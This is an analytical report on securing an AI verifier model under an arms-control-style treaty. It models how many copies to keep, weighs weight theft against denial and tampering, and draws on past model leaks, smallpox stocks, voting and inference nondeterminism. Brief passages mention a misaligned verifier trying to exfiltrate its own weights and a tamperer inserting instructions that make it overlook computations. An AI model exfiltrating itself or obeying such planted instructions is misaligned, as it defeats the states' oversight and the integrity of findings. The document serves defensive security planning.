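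Hardware limits how fast data can leave through the outgoing connection, so that even an attacker who controls the machines inside would need an impractically long time to send out the weights. At 10 kilobytes a second, a two-terabyte model would take more than six years. Thiergart and colleagues caution that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A verifier suits this design unusually well because it only has to send out one of three agreed answers. Such short answers would also be of little help for model distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's outputs.

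The remaining risk is that someone walks out with a disk. The draft requires two authorised people to be present in the secure areas at all times, and two to approve critical operations on the weights. It also bans wireless devices in those areas and requires interlocking doors at every entrance.

Current best practice falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the project behind the standard. The project aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, agrees that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need tens of billions of dollars, but proposes small pilot sites that would run models without training them. A verifier site would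 be closer to one of these pilots, though the parties might still struggle to pay for three sites.

Official American guidance is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers the computing equipment and leaves the building, staff and supply chain to separate work. Two rival states would probably find those three subjects the hardest to agree on.

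### Two leaks after distribution

RAND counts at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked beyond recovery. It cites Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed to its terms. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The files then spread by BitTorrent, which lets everyone who downloads a file also pass it on. Meta asked some websites to remove the files, but by then they were on too many private computers to recall. Within days, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on ordinary laptops.

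As far as the public record shows, nobody broke into Meta. The company had created many usable copies and relied on each recipient to keep its promise. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 1,000 recipients and that each independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the files. The chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. Applications and terms of use may make recipients more careful, but with so many of them, each would have to be almost perfectly reliable to make a leak unlikely.

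In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. People who tried it thought its answers came close to those of GPT-4, then the leading model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The copy was quantised (its numbers were rounded to make the file smaller) and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help to trace a file, but other people could still use it.

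A watermark might still deter custodians from leaking a verifier's weights if each copy had its own mark, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its custodian. But the different marks would give each copy a different hash, and the parties want to check every site against a single approved hash. They would have to approve each copy separately and check that the marks had not changed the verifier's findings.

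In the Mistral case, and very probably in Meta's, the leak began with someone the developer had allowed to have the weights. An agreement that lets its members copy the verifier for research or testing could fail the same way, however well the official sites are guarded. The leaks reveal little about t at a site with inspectors and locked doors, because neither company guarded its distributed copies as closely as two rival states would guard a verifier.

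### Smallpox and the copies missing from the list

Governments have tried before to limit how many places hold something dangerous that anyone with the right equipment can reproduce. In the 1970s, as vaccination was eliminating smallpox, dozens of laboratories still kept the virus. The World Health Organization asked them to destroy their stocks or hand them over. The request became more urgent in 1978, when a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in her building.

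By the mid-1980s only two official repositories of smallpox virus remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia later moved its stock to a laboratory near Novosibirsk. WHO teams inspect both sites, and no other laboratory is allowed to hold the live virus.

In July 2014, staff clearing a storage room on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland, found six sealed glass vials labelled as smallpox, which seemed to date from the 1950s. The laboratory had passed from one government agency to another in 1972, and evidently nobody had checked everything in its cold storage. Tests found that the virus in two of the vials could still grow. For about thirty years, at least one more place had held smallpox than the two officially recorded.

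The vials had survived a global search by governments that mostly wanted it to succeed. Nobody seems to have hidden them, but they were unguarded. A similar oversight could easily undo a limit on copies of a verifier. Suppose the parties keep three copies, each with a 2% yearly chance of theft, and an engineer has left a fourth on a test machine where the chance is 10%. The forgotten copy raises the chance that a thief gets at least one from the 5.88% the parties calculated to 15.3% (1 − 0.98³ × 0.9), so it adds more risk than the three official copies together.

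An inventory of weights would also be harder to complete than an inventory of vials. Growing more smallpox takes a laboratory and trained staff, but anyone with access to the weights can copy them with a single command. If an engineer claims to have deleted a file, inspectors can examine the machines they know about, but they can't prove that no other disk holds a copy. The parties would do better to record every copy from the day training begins than to search for strays years later. They would list each disk and test machine that ever holds the weights, and wipe or destroy each one in front of inspectors from both states.

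### Attacks run by AI agents

The value of t may rise because AI is changing what attackers can do, although a constant t simplifies the arithmetic. RAND found eight attack vectors that were probably out of reach for criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees but feasible for strong state hackers. Nevo expects AI models to increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If a criminal group could use AI agents to do work that once took a large team of specialists, some of those eight vectors might become feasible for it, and a site built to withstand criminals would no longer be secure enough.

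Cheap agents would also weaken the assumption that an attacker has the resources for only one attempt. A group with enough computing power could set agents to probe every site on the parties' list at once, and use what they learned at one site against the others. The second and third copies would then add about as much risk as the formula gives.

If t rose from 2% to 4%, the yearly risk with three copies would go from 5.88% to 11.5%. The increase should be smaller at a site with no outside connections, but isolation tends to be less complete than it looks. One of RAND's experts said that automated tests detected unintended communication about 300 times a year on the kind of classified network that is supposed to have no link to the internet. An agent that tried continuously would have a good chance of trying during one of those lapses.

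AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Nevo worries that defenders will be slower than attackers to use it, because they have to test and approve each new tool before using it on a critical system. A treaty site would probably be slower still, because both states would have to agree to every change.

The verifier might also try to copy its own weights out of the building if it is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour departs from what its developers intended. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a form of insider threat. Their draft has no measures specific to it yet, but they expect the defences against hostile states to cover much of the risk. For example, the cap on outgoing data applies whether a human or the model tries to send out the weights.

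### When a party is the custodian

All these calculations treat the thief as an outsider. The 2% figure doesn't apply to a party that holds a usable copy, because that party can already read the weights. If there are four copies and State A and State B each hold one, the formula gives a 7.76% yearly chance of theft. But this arrangement fails from the start if the aim is to keep the weights from both states.

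The parties might try to avoid this by giving State B a sealed machine that runs the verifier without revealing the weights. State B would then have to attack the machine, but under much better conditions than any outside thief, because it would employ the guards and control the cameras and the power supply. Its engineers could open the case, cut into the chips and measure their electrical signals for months without being stopped. According to RAND, many people think the weights are too large to leak through such signals, but a short decryption key might leak. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial AI chips don't claim to protect against physical attack.

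Rules that work inside a company are also much less effective here. A two-person rule works because the second person might refuse to help with a theft or might report it. If both people work for State B and their government orders them to copy the weights, neither is likely to refuse or report it.

A similar problem arose with smallpox. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after he defected in 1992 that the Soviet Union had produced large quantities of the virus as a weapon in the 1980s. If he is right, it did so while one of its laboratories was an official custodian of the virus, under an arrangement meant to keep it out of use.

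A neutral site reduces this danger but does not remove it. RAND's estimates mostly assume a foreign state stealing weights in secret. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home. The host government could pressure local employees, place its own people among the staff or send in soldiers. State A and State B could each insist on an inspector at the site, so that no one handles the weights without a witness from both sides. This would make secret theft much harder, as long as the host kept letting both inspectors in.

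## How many usable copies to keep

Each extra copy reduces the risk of denial by less than the one before it but adds almost as much risk of theft, so beyond some number another copy does more harm than good. That number depends on how bad denial and theft would each be.

### The stopping rule

Let L_D be the loss if the parties cannot use any copy for a year, and L_T the loss if a thief gets the weights. L_D would include the collapse of an agreement because nobody could settle an accusation. L_T would include whatever a cheat gains by practising against the model in private, plus any other harm a thief could do with it. Both losses can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one.

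With u and t as the yearly chances of denial and theft at one site, n copies give:

expected loss = L_D × u^n + L_T × (1 − (1 − t)^n)

One more copy prevents a denial only in years when all the existing copies fail and the new one doesn't, which has chance u^n × (1 − u). It adds a theft only in years when thieves miss all the existing copies and get the new one, which has chance t × (1 − t)^n. Going from n to n + 1 copies is therefore worthwhile while:

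L_D × u^n × (1 − u) > L_T × t × (1 − t)^n

In the example, which uses an invented 10% risk of denial and 2% risk of theft for each copy, a second copy cuts the risk of denial by 9 percentage points and adds 1.96 points of theft risk. A third cuts the risk of denial by only 0.9 points and adds 1.92 points of theft risk. If denial and theft would cause equal losses, the parties should stop at two copies. The table gives the expected yearly loss for three cases, with the smaller of the two losses set at 100.

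| Copies | Equal losses | Theft ten times worse | Denial ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 40.6 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 58.9 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 77.6 | 7.9 |

The best number of copies is two if theft and denial cause equal losses, one if theft is ten times worse, and three if denial is ten times worse. Theft might be ten times worse if the verifier is a frontier model that could also help with cyberattacks. A small model that can only read data-centre logs would be worth much less to a thief.

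The states need only a rough estimate of how bad theft is relative to denial. A second copy is worthwhile unless theft is more than 4.6 times as bad as denial. A third is worthwhile only if denial is more than 2.1 times as bad as theft, and a fourth only if it is about 21 times as bad. These thresholds are roughly a factor of ten apart because each copy divides the risk of denial by ten, so a tenfold error in the estimate changes the best number by only about one copy. Two copies are a fairly safe choice for states that can't agree on an estimate. If theft is ten times as bad as denial, the expected harm with two copies is about a third higher than with the best number. If denial is ten times as bad as theft, it is about twice as high as with the best number, compared with fifteen times as high for a single copy.

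The rule leaves out the price of building and guarding the sites, and including it could only lower the number of copies to keep. The rule counts only copies whose findings both states would accept.

If theft were more than 45 times as bad as denial, the best number of copies would be zero, so the parties should not build the verifier. Health officials faced a similar choice over smallpox once only two laboratories held the virus. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999), many countries that had recently suffered from smallpox wanted the stocks destroyed, while some scientists feared losing irreplaceable research material. In January 1999, five of the nine members of the World Health Organization's expert committee voted for immediate destruction, two for destruction after a five-year review and two for keeping the virus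 indefinitely. The members had much the same facts but weighed the two losses differently. Both laboratories still hold the virus, and WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* list visits to one in November 2025 and to the other in spring 2026.

### Zlatić's score and two alternatives

Zlatić (2026), in *Robust secret storage in networks*, combines the two risks in one score:

F = αS + (1 − α)(1 − H)

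S (survivability) is the probability that the information survives a failure. H (hackability) is the probability that an attacker collects all of it. α is the probability that an event is a failure rather than an attack. F is then the probability that the information remains both intact and secret after an event.

Most of the paper is about information split into pieces across a network, but an appendix covers the case where every site holds a full copy. If each of n sites fails with probability p and is hacked with probability q, the chance that at least one copy survives is S = 1 − p^n, and the chance that a hacker gets at least one is H = 1 − (1 − q)^n. When α is one half, the score F is the average of S and 1 − H. In the paper's example, p is 10% and q is 2%, so F is 94.0% for one copy, 97.5% for two and 97.0% for three.

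Two copies are again the best choice because the calculation is almost the same. An extra copy changes F by α·p^n·(1 − p) − (1 − α)·q·(1 − q)^n, which is the stopping rule with α in place of L_D and 1 − α in place of L_T. The best number is one copy when α is 1/11 and three when α is 10/11.

However, α describes how often each kind of event happens, but not how much damage it does. If thefts were rare but disastrous, α would be close to one and F would favour many copies, even though L_T might be large enough to justify only one. To account for both frequency and damage, the parties could multiply α by L_D and 1 − α by L_T. They would also have to estimate p and q differently from u and t, because p and q in Zlatić's model are the chances that a site fails or is hacked once an event of that kind is under way, whereas u and t are chances per year.

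Two rival states may never agree on L_D and L_T. In *Beyond Just Data Privacy*, Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina (2007) do without such values. They cap the chance of a break-in at what the owner will tolerate over a fixed period, such as ten years, and then find the design least likely to lose the data. In the example, a cap of 5% a year on theft would allow two copies, since three would have a 5.88% chance of theft each year. A cap of 20% over ten years would allow only one. State A could propose a cap, and State B could work out how much risk of denial it would leave. They would then bargain over a probability, which is likely easier than agreeing on the value of the treaty.

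Levitin, Hausken and colleagues (2012), in *Data survivability vs. security in information systems*, treat survival, secrecy and cost as separate aims and discard any design that another design matches or beats on all three. This helps when the data can be split into blocks and arranged in thousands of ways. With full copies, the method eliminates nothing, because each extra copy improves availability but worsens secrecy. The parties would still have to choose among all the possible numbers of copies.

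### Sites that share a weakness

All the calculations so far treat the sites as independent, and Zlatić defers to later work the case of hacking that spreads from site to site. The next table shows the effect of a second copy when half of all denials, half of all thefts, or half of both come from events that affect both sites.

| What the two sites share | Denial risk removed by the second copy | Theft risk added by the second copy |
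|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.00 points | 1.96 points |
| Half of denials | 4.75 points | 1.96 points |
| Half of thefts | 9.00 points | 0.98 points |
| Half of both | 4.75 points | 0.98 points |

Near-identical sites (the bottom row) have roughly the same ratio of benefit to risk as fully separate ones, so a second copy passes the stopping rule about as easily in either case. But with equal losses, the net improvement from that copy is only 3.8 points for near-identical sites, compared with 7.0 for separate ones.

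The second row describes two sites under one government with different staff and security systems. The parties take on all the extra theft risk but get only about half the protection against denial. The third row, with two governments and one set of security software, is hard to achieve in practice, though it looks ideal. A faulty update could stop both sites, moving them towards the bottom row.

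For a second copy, completely separating near-identical sites (moving from the bottom row to the top) adds 0.98 points of theft risk and removes another 4.25 points of denial risk. This is worthwhile unless theft is more than about four times as bad as denial. Separation helps less for a third copy, because even a fully separate one removes only 0.9 points of denial risk.

*Ekiden* (2018), a system that runs blockchain programs inside sealed processors, involves the same conflict. It stores its decryption keys on several processors because a key held on only one could be lost with it, but each additional processor gives attackers another target. The designers concluded that the right balance depends on the threat. They assumed that attackers could read the secrets of a small fraction of the processors, and limited access to the keys accordingly. A verifier could use the same assumption if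 its sites had different kinds of chip. If they all used the same kind, a newly discovered flaw could expose every site rather than a small fraction of them.

### The weakest site

Suppose the first site has a 2% chance of theft and the only available second site has an 8% chance. A thief who can make one attempt and knows which site is weaker will choose the second, raising the risk from 2% to 8%. A thief who can try both has a 9.84% chance of succeeding at least once. The second copy reduces denial risk by 9 percentage points, so it is still barely worthwhile if theft and denial would cause equal losses. Using the same site for a third copy would clearly be a mistake.

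If all the sites were equally secure and the only danger was a thief with a single attempt, only the budget would limit how many copies the parties could keep. The stopping rule sets a limit because a thief may try several sites, or because each site may face its own thieves and insiders.

According to *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009), a defender against chance events should spend money at the priority sites where it has the most effect, but a defender against an opponent who picks the target should spread the money to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. A verifier needs both kinds of defence, so the best place for the next flood barrier may be in a different country from the best place for the next guard.

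The parties could refuse to give a copy to weakly defended sites. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes how American nuclear regulators define a "design basis threat", an attacking force of a stated size and skill that a site must be able to defeat. Mock attackers then try to break in. *Time to Downsize America's Bloated Nuclear Weapons Complex*, a report by POGO, a group that campaigns on government waste, says that US Army Special Forces easily "stole" enough material for a nuclear explosion in a 1997 test at Los Alamos. The test required them to take more uranium than one person could carry, whereas someone stealing a verifier might need to carry only a disk.

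### One budget for several sites

*Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender who divides a fixed budget between building spare units and protecting them. The chance that an attack on a unit succeeds depends on how much effort each side has put into attacking or protecting it.

If splitting one site's budget between two sites doubles each site's chance of theft, and splitting it among three triples it, the total theft risk is 7.84% for two copies and 16.9% for three. The second copy adds 5.84 points of theft risk and removes 9 points of denial risk, so it is still worthwhile if theft and denial cause equal losses. The third adds 9.1 points of theft risk, which slightly outweighs its benefit even if denial is ten times as bad as theft. In that case, the best number of copies falls from three to two.

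The same cuts could make the sites easier to deny. Levitin and Hausken's attacker wants to stop the system from supplying its users, not to steal from it, and thinner protection helps that attacker too. If each of two sites had a 20% annual chance of denial, the parties would lose both in 4% of years. The second copy would then remove 6 points of denial risk and add 5.84 points of theft risk, so it would barely be worth keeping.

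It is uncertain whether halving a site's budget doubles its risk. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure. A larger force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers, guards may leave the work to one another, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of these three mechanisms.

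Bunn showed how much such results depend on the assumed numbers. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn changed this to a 15% proportional reduction, and the force never became worthless. The parties could divide the guards between two sites without much loss if the first few provide most of a site's protection, but dividing them could leave both sites vulnerable if each needs a minimum number to be safe.

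### Ten years instead of one

The risk of being denied access accumulates over ten years, as the risk of theft does, so the ten-year theft risks of 18% for one copy and 45% for three aren't enough to show that the parties should keep fewer copies. Unlike a denial, a theft is permanent, so one way to compare the two is to count the years each affects. The table assumes that a denial lasts one year and that a theft is never discovered and affects the year it happens and every later year.

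| Copies | Expected years without any usable copy | Expected years with the weights stolen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.94 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.73 | 2.74 |

If a year of either is equally bad, keeping one copy is as good as keeping two. Two copies were clearly better in the one-year calculation, so a long service life is a reason to keep fewer.

This is also a reason to replace the model. If the parties retired the weights every three years, a second copy would prevent 0.27 years of denial in each term and add only 0.11 years of exposure. Each new model would have to differ enough from the old one that practising against the old one didn't help. Both states would also have to approve each new verifier, which would give an unwilling state another chance to stall.

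### The motive for denial

The rule treats u as fixed, but the existence of other copies may change it. With a single site, State A can block a finding by persuading the host to close the site. If a second site takes over after 24 hours and State A has no influence there, closing the first only delays the finding briefly, and State A may decide this isn't worth the diplomatic damage.

Suppose that half of the 10% comes from deliberate closures like this, and that these closures stop once there is a second site. Each site's chance of denial then falls to 5%, and the chance of losing both falls from 1% to 0.25%. The chance of losing at least one site drops from 19% to just under 10%, so two sites would bring no more closures than one did. This also weakens the case for a third copy, which would remove only 0.24 percentage points of denial risk. Denial would have to be about eight times as bad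 as theft to justify it.

However, a host that is reluctant to wreck an agreement might close its site more readily if it knows that the parties have another. And if State A can get both sites closed, the second copy doesn't discourage it from trying.

There is little direct evidence on how many usable copies to keep. Nuclear strategists make a related argument about missiles. The Lexington Institute's opinion piece *How Cutting Nuclear Arsenals Can Make World War Three More Likely* claims that badly chosen cuts could make war more likely by making targeting easier for an attacker. The comparison is loose because surviving missiles can strike back, while a surviving copy of a verifier can only produce a finding.

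### Which inputs anyone has measured

None of the models described here includes measured values for a site holding AI weights. Zlatić assumes that p, q and α can be inferred from past failures and attacks, or estimated from detailed knowledge of the system. Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina treat each site's probabilities as known in advance. RAND's feasibility scores are not yearly rates, and the American order against Fable 5 is a single event. L_D and L_T depend on what each state values, so no experiment will determine them.

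Tests could supply some of the missing numbers. Bunn wrote in 2004 that there were no public data on how strongly the size of a guard force affects its performance, but thought that mock attacks could provide some. Mock attacks had already exposed weaknesses, even though the defenders knew when a test was coming. Having a team try to remove a dummy file from each verifier site would help show how often a serious attempt succeeds. To get t, the parties would still have to estimate how often anyone makes a serious attempt. A drill that shut the first site without warning would show whether the second could deliver a finding within 72 hours, but it would not show how likely a government is to close the first.

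Knowing roughly which risk is larger may be enough to decide on a second copy. If the losses are equal and the sites are independent, a second copy meets the rule whenever a site is more likely to suffer a denial than a theft, as long as both chances are below one half. Deciding on a third copy takes more precise estimates. With equal losses and a theft chance t of 2%, the denial chance u would have to exceed about 15%. A u that high may be too pessimistic for a quiet year, but if a serious dispute raised it to 30%, a third copy would remove 6.3 points of denial risk, easily justifying the 1.92 points of theft risk it would add.

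## Tampering with one copy among several

Each extra copy adds to the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one. But someone who alters a copy gains nothing until the parties use it and believe the result, so an extra copy can raise or lower the risk of tampering, depending on whether the sites check one another's findings.

### Letting the copies vote

Suppose each copy has a 2% chance of having been secretly altered by the time a challenge arrives, and that an altered copy always gives a wrong finding. The 2% is invented, like the other figures in this example. With one copy, the parties get a wrong finding 2% of the time and see no sign of the tampering.

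If two copies judge each case, exactly one of them is altered 3.92% of the time (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). The parties then have two different answers and can't tell which is right. They could agree to accept only matching findings, which would be wrong at most 0.04% of the time. But then State A could block a finding by altering either copy, so obstruction would be as easy as theft.

A third copy can break the tie. If a is the chance that a copy is altered, a majority of three is wrong only if at least two are:

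chance of a wrong majority ≤ 3a²(1 − a) + a³

This comes to 0.12%. It is an upper limit because two altered copies might give different wrong answers, leaving no majority.

| Copies judging each case | Wrong finding accepted, at most | At least one copy altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 (both must agree) | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.12% | 5.88% |
| 5 (majority) | 0.008% | 9.61% |

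Adding copies makes wrong findings rarer but disputes more common. With three copies, about one case in 17 would have at least one altered copy, and the state that lost the vote would argue that the dissenting copy was the unaltered one. The parties would therefore have to agree beforehand that a two-to-one finding counts.

Copies that serve only as spares provide none of this protection. If a second site takes over when the first fails to report, only one copy judges each case. State A could alter the copy at the second site and then get the first site closed. If it could always send a case to an altered copy, three copies would give a wrong finding 5.88% of the time, almost three times the rate for one copy.

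Voting also leaves fewer spare copies, because it needs at least two working sites. With a 10% chance of denial at each site, the parties lose all three sites in 0.1% of years but have fewer than two left in 2.8%. State A would also have to send its secret records to three sites instead of one, which gives thieves three places to steal them from.

The arithmetic assumes that an attacker must alter each copy separately. If half of all tampering happened before the copies were made, or through an update sent to every site, a majority vote of three copies would be wrong about 1.03% of the time. In nearly all of those cases the three copies would agree, so the parties would have no warning.

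### What a file hash leaves unchecked

A matching hash proves, for practical purposes, that a file contains the same numbers as the one the parties approved. It does not cover the program that runs the weights, the chips that program runs on, or the records and instructions the verifier receives.

A hash check can catch altered weights without a vote among the copies, and the parties should run one every time a site loads the file, including after restoring a backup. But a tamperer could leave the weights alone and add a line to the verifier's instructions telling it to overlook certain computations. Remote attestation can extend the check to the program, provided both states trust the chipmaker. Comparing findings from several sites tests the whole system at once, as long as the tamperer hasn't made the same change at every site.

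### How libraries' copies check one another

Libraries faced a related problem when academic journals moved to the web. They had owned paper copies but now rented access to the publisher's copy, which could change or disappear. LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", gives each library a cheap computer that keeps its own copy. About 50 libraries had been testing the first version since 1999. Publishers didn't sign their files, so the libraries had no approved hash to check against. The best evidence that a copy was correct was that it matched many others obtained independently.

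Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, describe an improved way for the computers to audit one another. With the settings they tested, each computer checks its copy of a journal's yearly run about every three months:

1. It invites 20 computers, chosen at random from a list of those it has recently dealt with, to vote.
2. Each voter computes a new hash of its own copy, mixed with random numbers for that poll so that it can't reuse an old answer.
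3. If at least ten valid votes arrive and no more than three disagree, the computer keeps its copy. If no more than three agree, it fetches a replacement from one of the voters that disagreed and counts again.
4. Any result in between raises an alarm, and librarians investigate.

An attacker can't hurry this process, because each computer decides when to call its own polls. Voting also takes a lot of computation, which makes it hard to maintain many fake voters. After each successful poll, the computer removes from its list many of the voters it relied on and adds some run by institutions its librarians know. Repairs add little risk of theft, since a computer sends a replacement file only to a computer that has shown in an earlier vote that it had the same file.

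Maniatis and colleagues tested the design in simulations with 1,000 computers against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The attacker takes over many of the machines at the start, for instance through a shared software flaw, and coordinates them perfectly. For up to 20 years, these machines behave normally while recommending one another to other computers. They then vote for the altered version only in polls they are sure to win without raising an alarm.

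With the strongest setting for refreshing the lists, this attacker never corrupted more than half of the copies when it controlled up to 34% of the machines. Between 35% and 40%, the attack succeeded in at most 12% of runs. With a weaker setting, it began to succeed at about 23%. Even when every machine suffered unnoticed damage about once in five years, the average library would see a false alarm only about once in 120 years.

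Attackers could disrupt the system more easily than they could change the record. An attacker with a few machines could trigger a false alarm somewhere in about six months. One with the computing power of about 60 machines could keep the others so busy that polls failed, although the system would detect this within nine months. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* (Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, 2005) addresses this weakness by having computers call polls at the same rate whatever happens and limit how many invitations they consider.

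These results come from simulations, and a verifier could not match the system's scale. LOCKSS is strong because each computer draws its voters from a large population, and because libraries don't need to hide a journal from one another's staff. Thieves would almost certainly steal a verifier kept at a thousand sites, and with only three sites, a state that controlled one would have a third of the votes.

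The sites could compare hashes and run the same test cases every week, before anything has gone wrong and while neither state has a finding at stake. If they discovered an altered copy then, they could repair it, whereas discovering it 60 hours into a challenge could invalidate the finding. Test cases would still miss a change that takes effect only when the records contain a secret trigger.

### Why unaltered copies can disagree

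The library computers compare files, which either match or don't. Verifier sites would have to compare findings, and two sites with the same weights and records can produce different text even if nobody has tampered with either.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model scores the possible next tokens, and the software usually picks at random among the likelier ones. The sites can remove this randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token or by using the same seed, the starting number for the random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from numerical differences, which a shared seed doesn't fix.

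Computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same short multiplication comes to 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Differences like this usually have no effect. But if two tokens have almost the same score, one site may choose "consistent" where the other chooses "however", and each then continues from its own text.

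In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models in 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of chips and in how many requests the software processed together. Even though they always took the highest-scoring token, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied across set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The set-up therefore affected the answers as well as the wording, and changes in the answers are more worrying for a verifier that reports only an answer.

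Even a single machine's output can vary for the same request, because servers process requests in groups and the size of the group can change the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending a large model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

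*MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing the group size alters the next token between 0.32% and 1.27% of the time for five models on three tests. At 0.5% per token, a 1,000-token chain of reasoning would have less than a 1% chance of coming out the same if the changes were independent. *LLM-42* (2026) also finds that mismatched tokens are rare, and that most of the divergence between two texts follows from the first mismatch.

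### How far the differences can be removed

The variation from group size is largely solved. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The new calculations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Popular software for running language models has since adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang did so. The delay would matter little for a verifier that handles a few challenges a year, and such a verifier could instead avoid the variation by processing one case at a time.

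Differences between types of chip are harder to remove. Yuan and colleagues keep the weights in a compact 16-bit format but do the arithmetic in 32 bits, so rounding errors are seldom large enough to change a token. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) go further and fix the order of the additions in the model's linear layers, which do most of the calculation. They tested three small models on four sets of problems, using three types of Nvidia chip.

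| Method | Problems on which at least two types of chip gave different text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic | 31% to 100% |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 0% to 0.51% |
| 32-bit arithmetic in a fixed order | 0%, except 0.08% in one of the 12 combinations |

The 0.08% was a single problem, and its final answer was the same on all three chips. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, because they had not fixed the order of additions there. They ran each model on one chip at a time and tested only Nvidia's products. A verifier able to judge frontier AI work would probably need many chips working together, so these results are encouraging but don't yet show that the outputs of two large sites would match.

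Inputs have to match as well. One model's standard instructions included the current date, and test runs that continued past midnight showed up to 37.6% divergence unrelated to the chips. Two verifier sites in different time zones could easily have the same problem.

Any remaining differences would make voting less useful. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of giving a different answer because of rounding, apart from any tampering. Using the earlier 2% for tampering, at least one of three copies would then depart from the expected answer in about 19% of cases, while at least one would be altered in only 5.88%. The parties would soon learn to dismiss disagreements as rounding, which would help tampering go unnoticed. Rounding would also matter most in borderline cases, where the two states are likely to argue hardest.

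The simplest way to get identical outputs from every copy is to install the same chips and software at every site, but one shared flaw could then make every copy produce the same wrong finding. If the work by Cooper and colleagues holds up for large models, the parties could at least mix generations of Nvidia chips. Mixing chips from different manufacturers would protect better against pressure on one company or its government, but getting identical outputs from them remains an open problem.

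Investigators could also check afterwards whether rounding explains a disagreement. Badash and colleagues built software that exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and it matched the real chips in all 100,000 random tests. An auditor who knows which chip a site used could repeat these calculations and check whether they lead to the site's reported result. The method doesn't yet cover attention or other manufacturers' chips, and nobody has shown that it could replay a whole case within 72 hours.

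*DiFR* (2025) proposes accepting small differences. An auditor runs a trusted copy with the same seed and measures how far the site's tokens depart from the trusted copy's. In tests, this reliably exposed models that had been compressed or run with faulty settings. But Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could hide harmful changes among the differences auditors ignore. *DiFR* also relies on checking a random sample of outputs, where systematic faults will eventually show up. A tamperer who interfered with only one disputed case would probably escape such a sample, so the parties would have to check every finding that decides a challenge.

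## Backup and disaster recovery for a file that seldom changes

A copy that votes has to be running, but a spare can stay on a disk in a safe as long as its custodian can get it working before the deadline. Governments and companies have decades of experience with such spares, but mostly for records that change throughout the day, whereas a verifier's weights change only when both states approve a new version.

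### How much data to lose and how long to wait

*Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010), written for the US standards agency NIST, explains the usual terms. The **recovery point** is the moment before a failure to which the owner can restore the data. If a bank copies its accounts at midnight and its computers fail at noon, the recovery point is midnight and the bank loses twelve hours of payment records. The **recovery time** is how long a system may stay down before the harm becomes unacceptable.

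The recovery point, meaning how recent the last backup is, hardly matters for weights. A disk written on the day the parties approved the model still holds the correct weights two years later, so restoring from even a very old cold copy loses no data.

Some of the usual backup advice is reversed for a file that seldom changes. ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 "백업 포기 사실무근"…'실시간 무중단' 안전성 강화* describes a dispute over whether a South Korean government data centre should keep offline backups. Staff have to carry offline copies to another building, usually once a month, so a disaster could wipe out a month of records. The cloud companies at the centre chose instead to copy data continuously through a private line. A verifier would gain almost nothing from such a line, and an intruder at one site might use it to reach the other.

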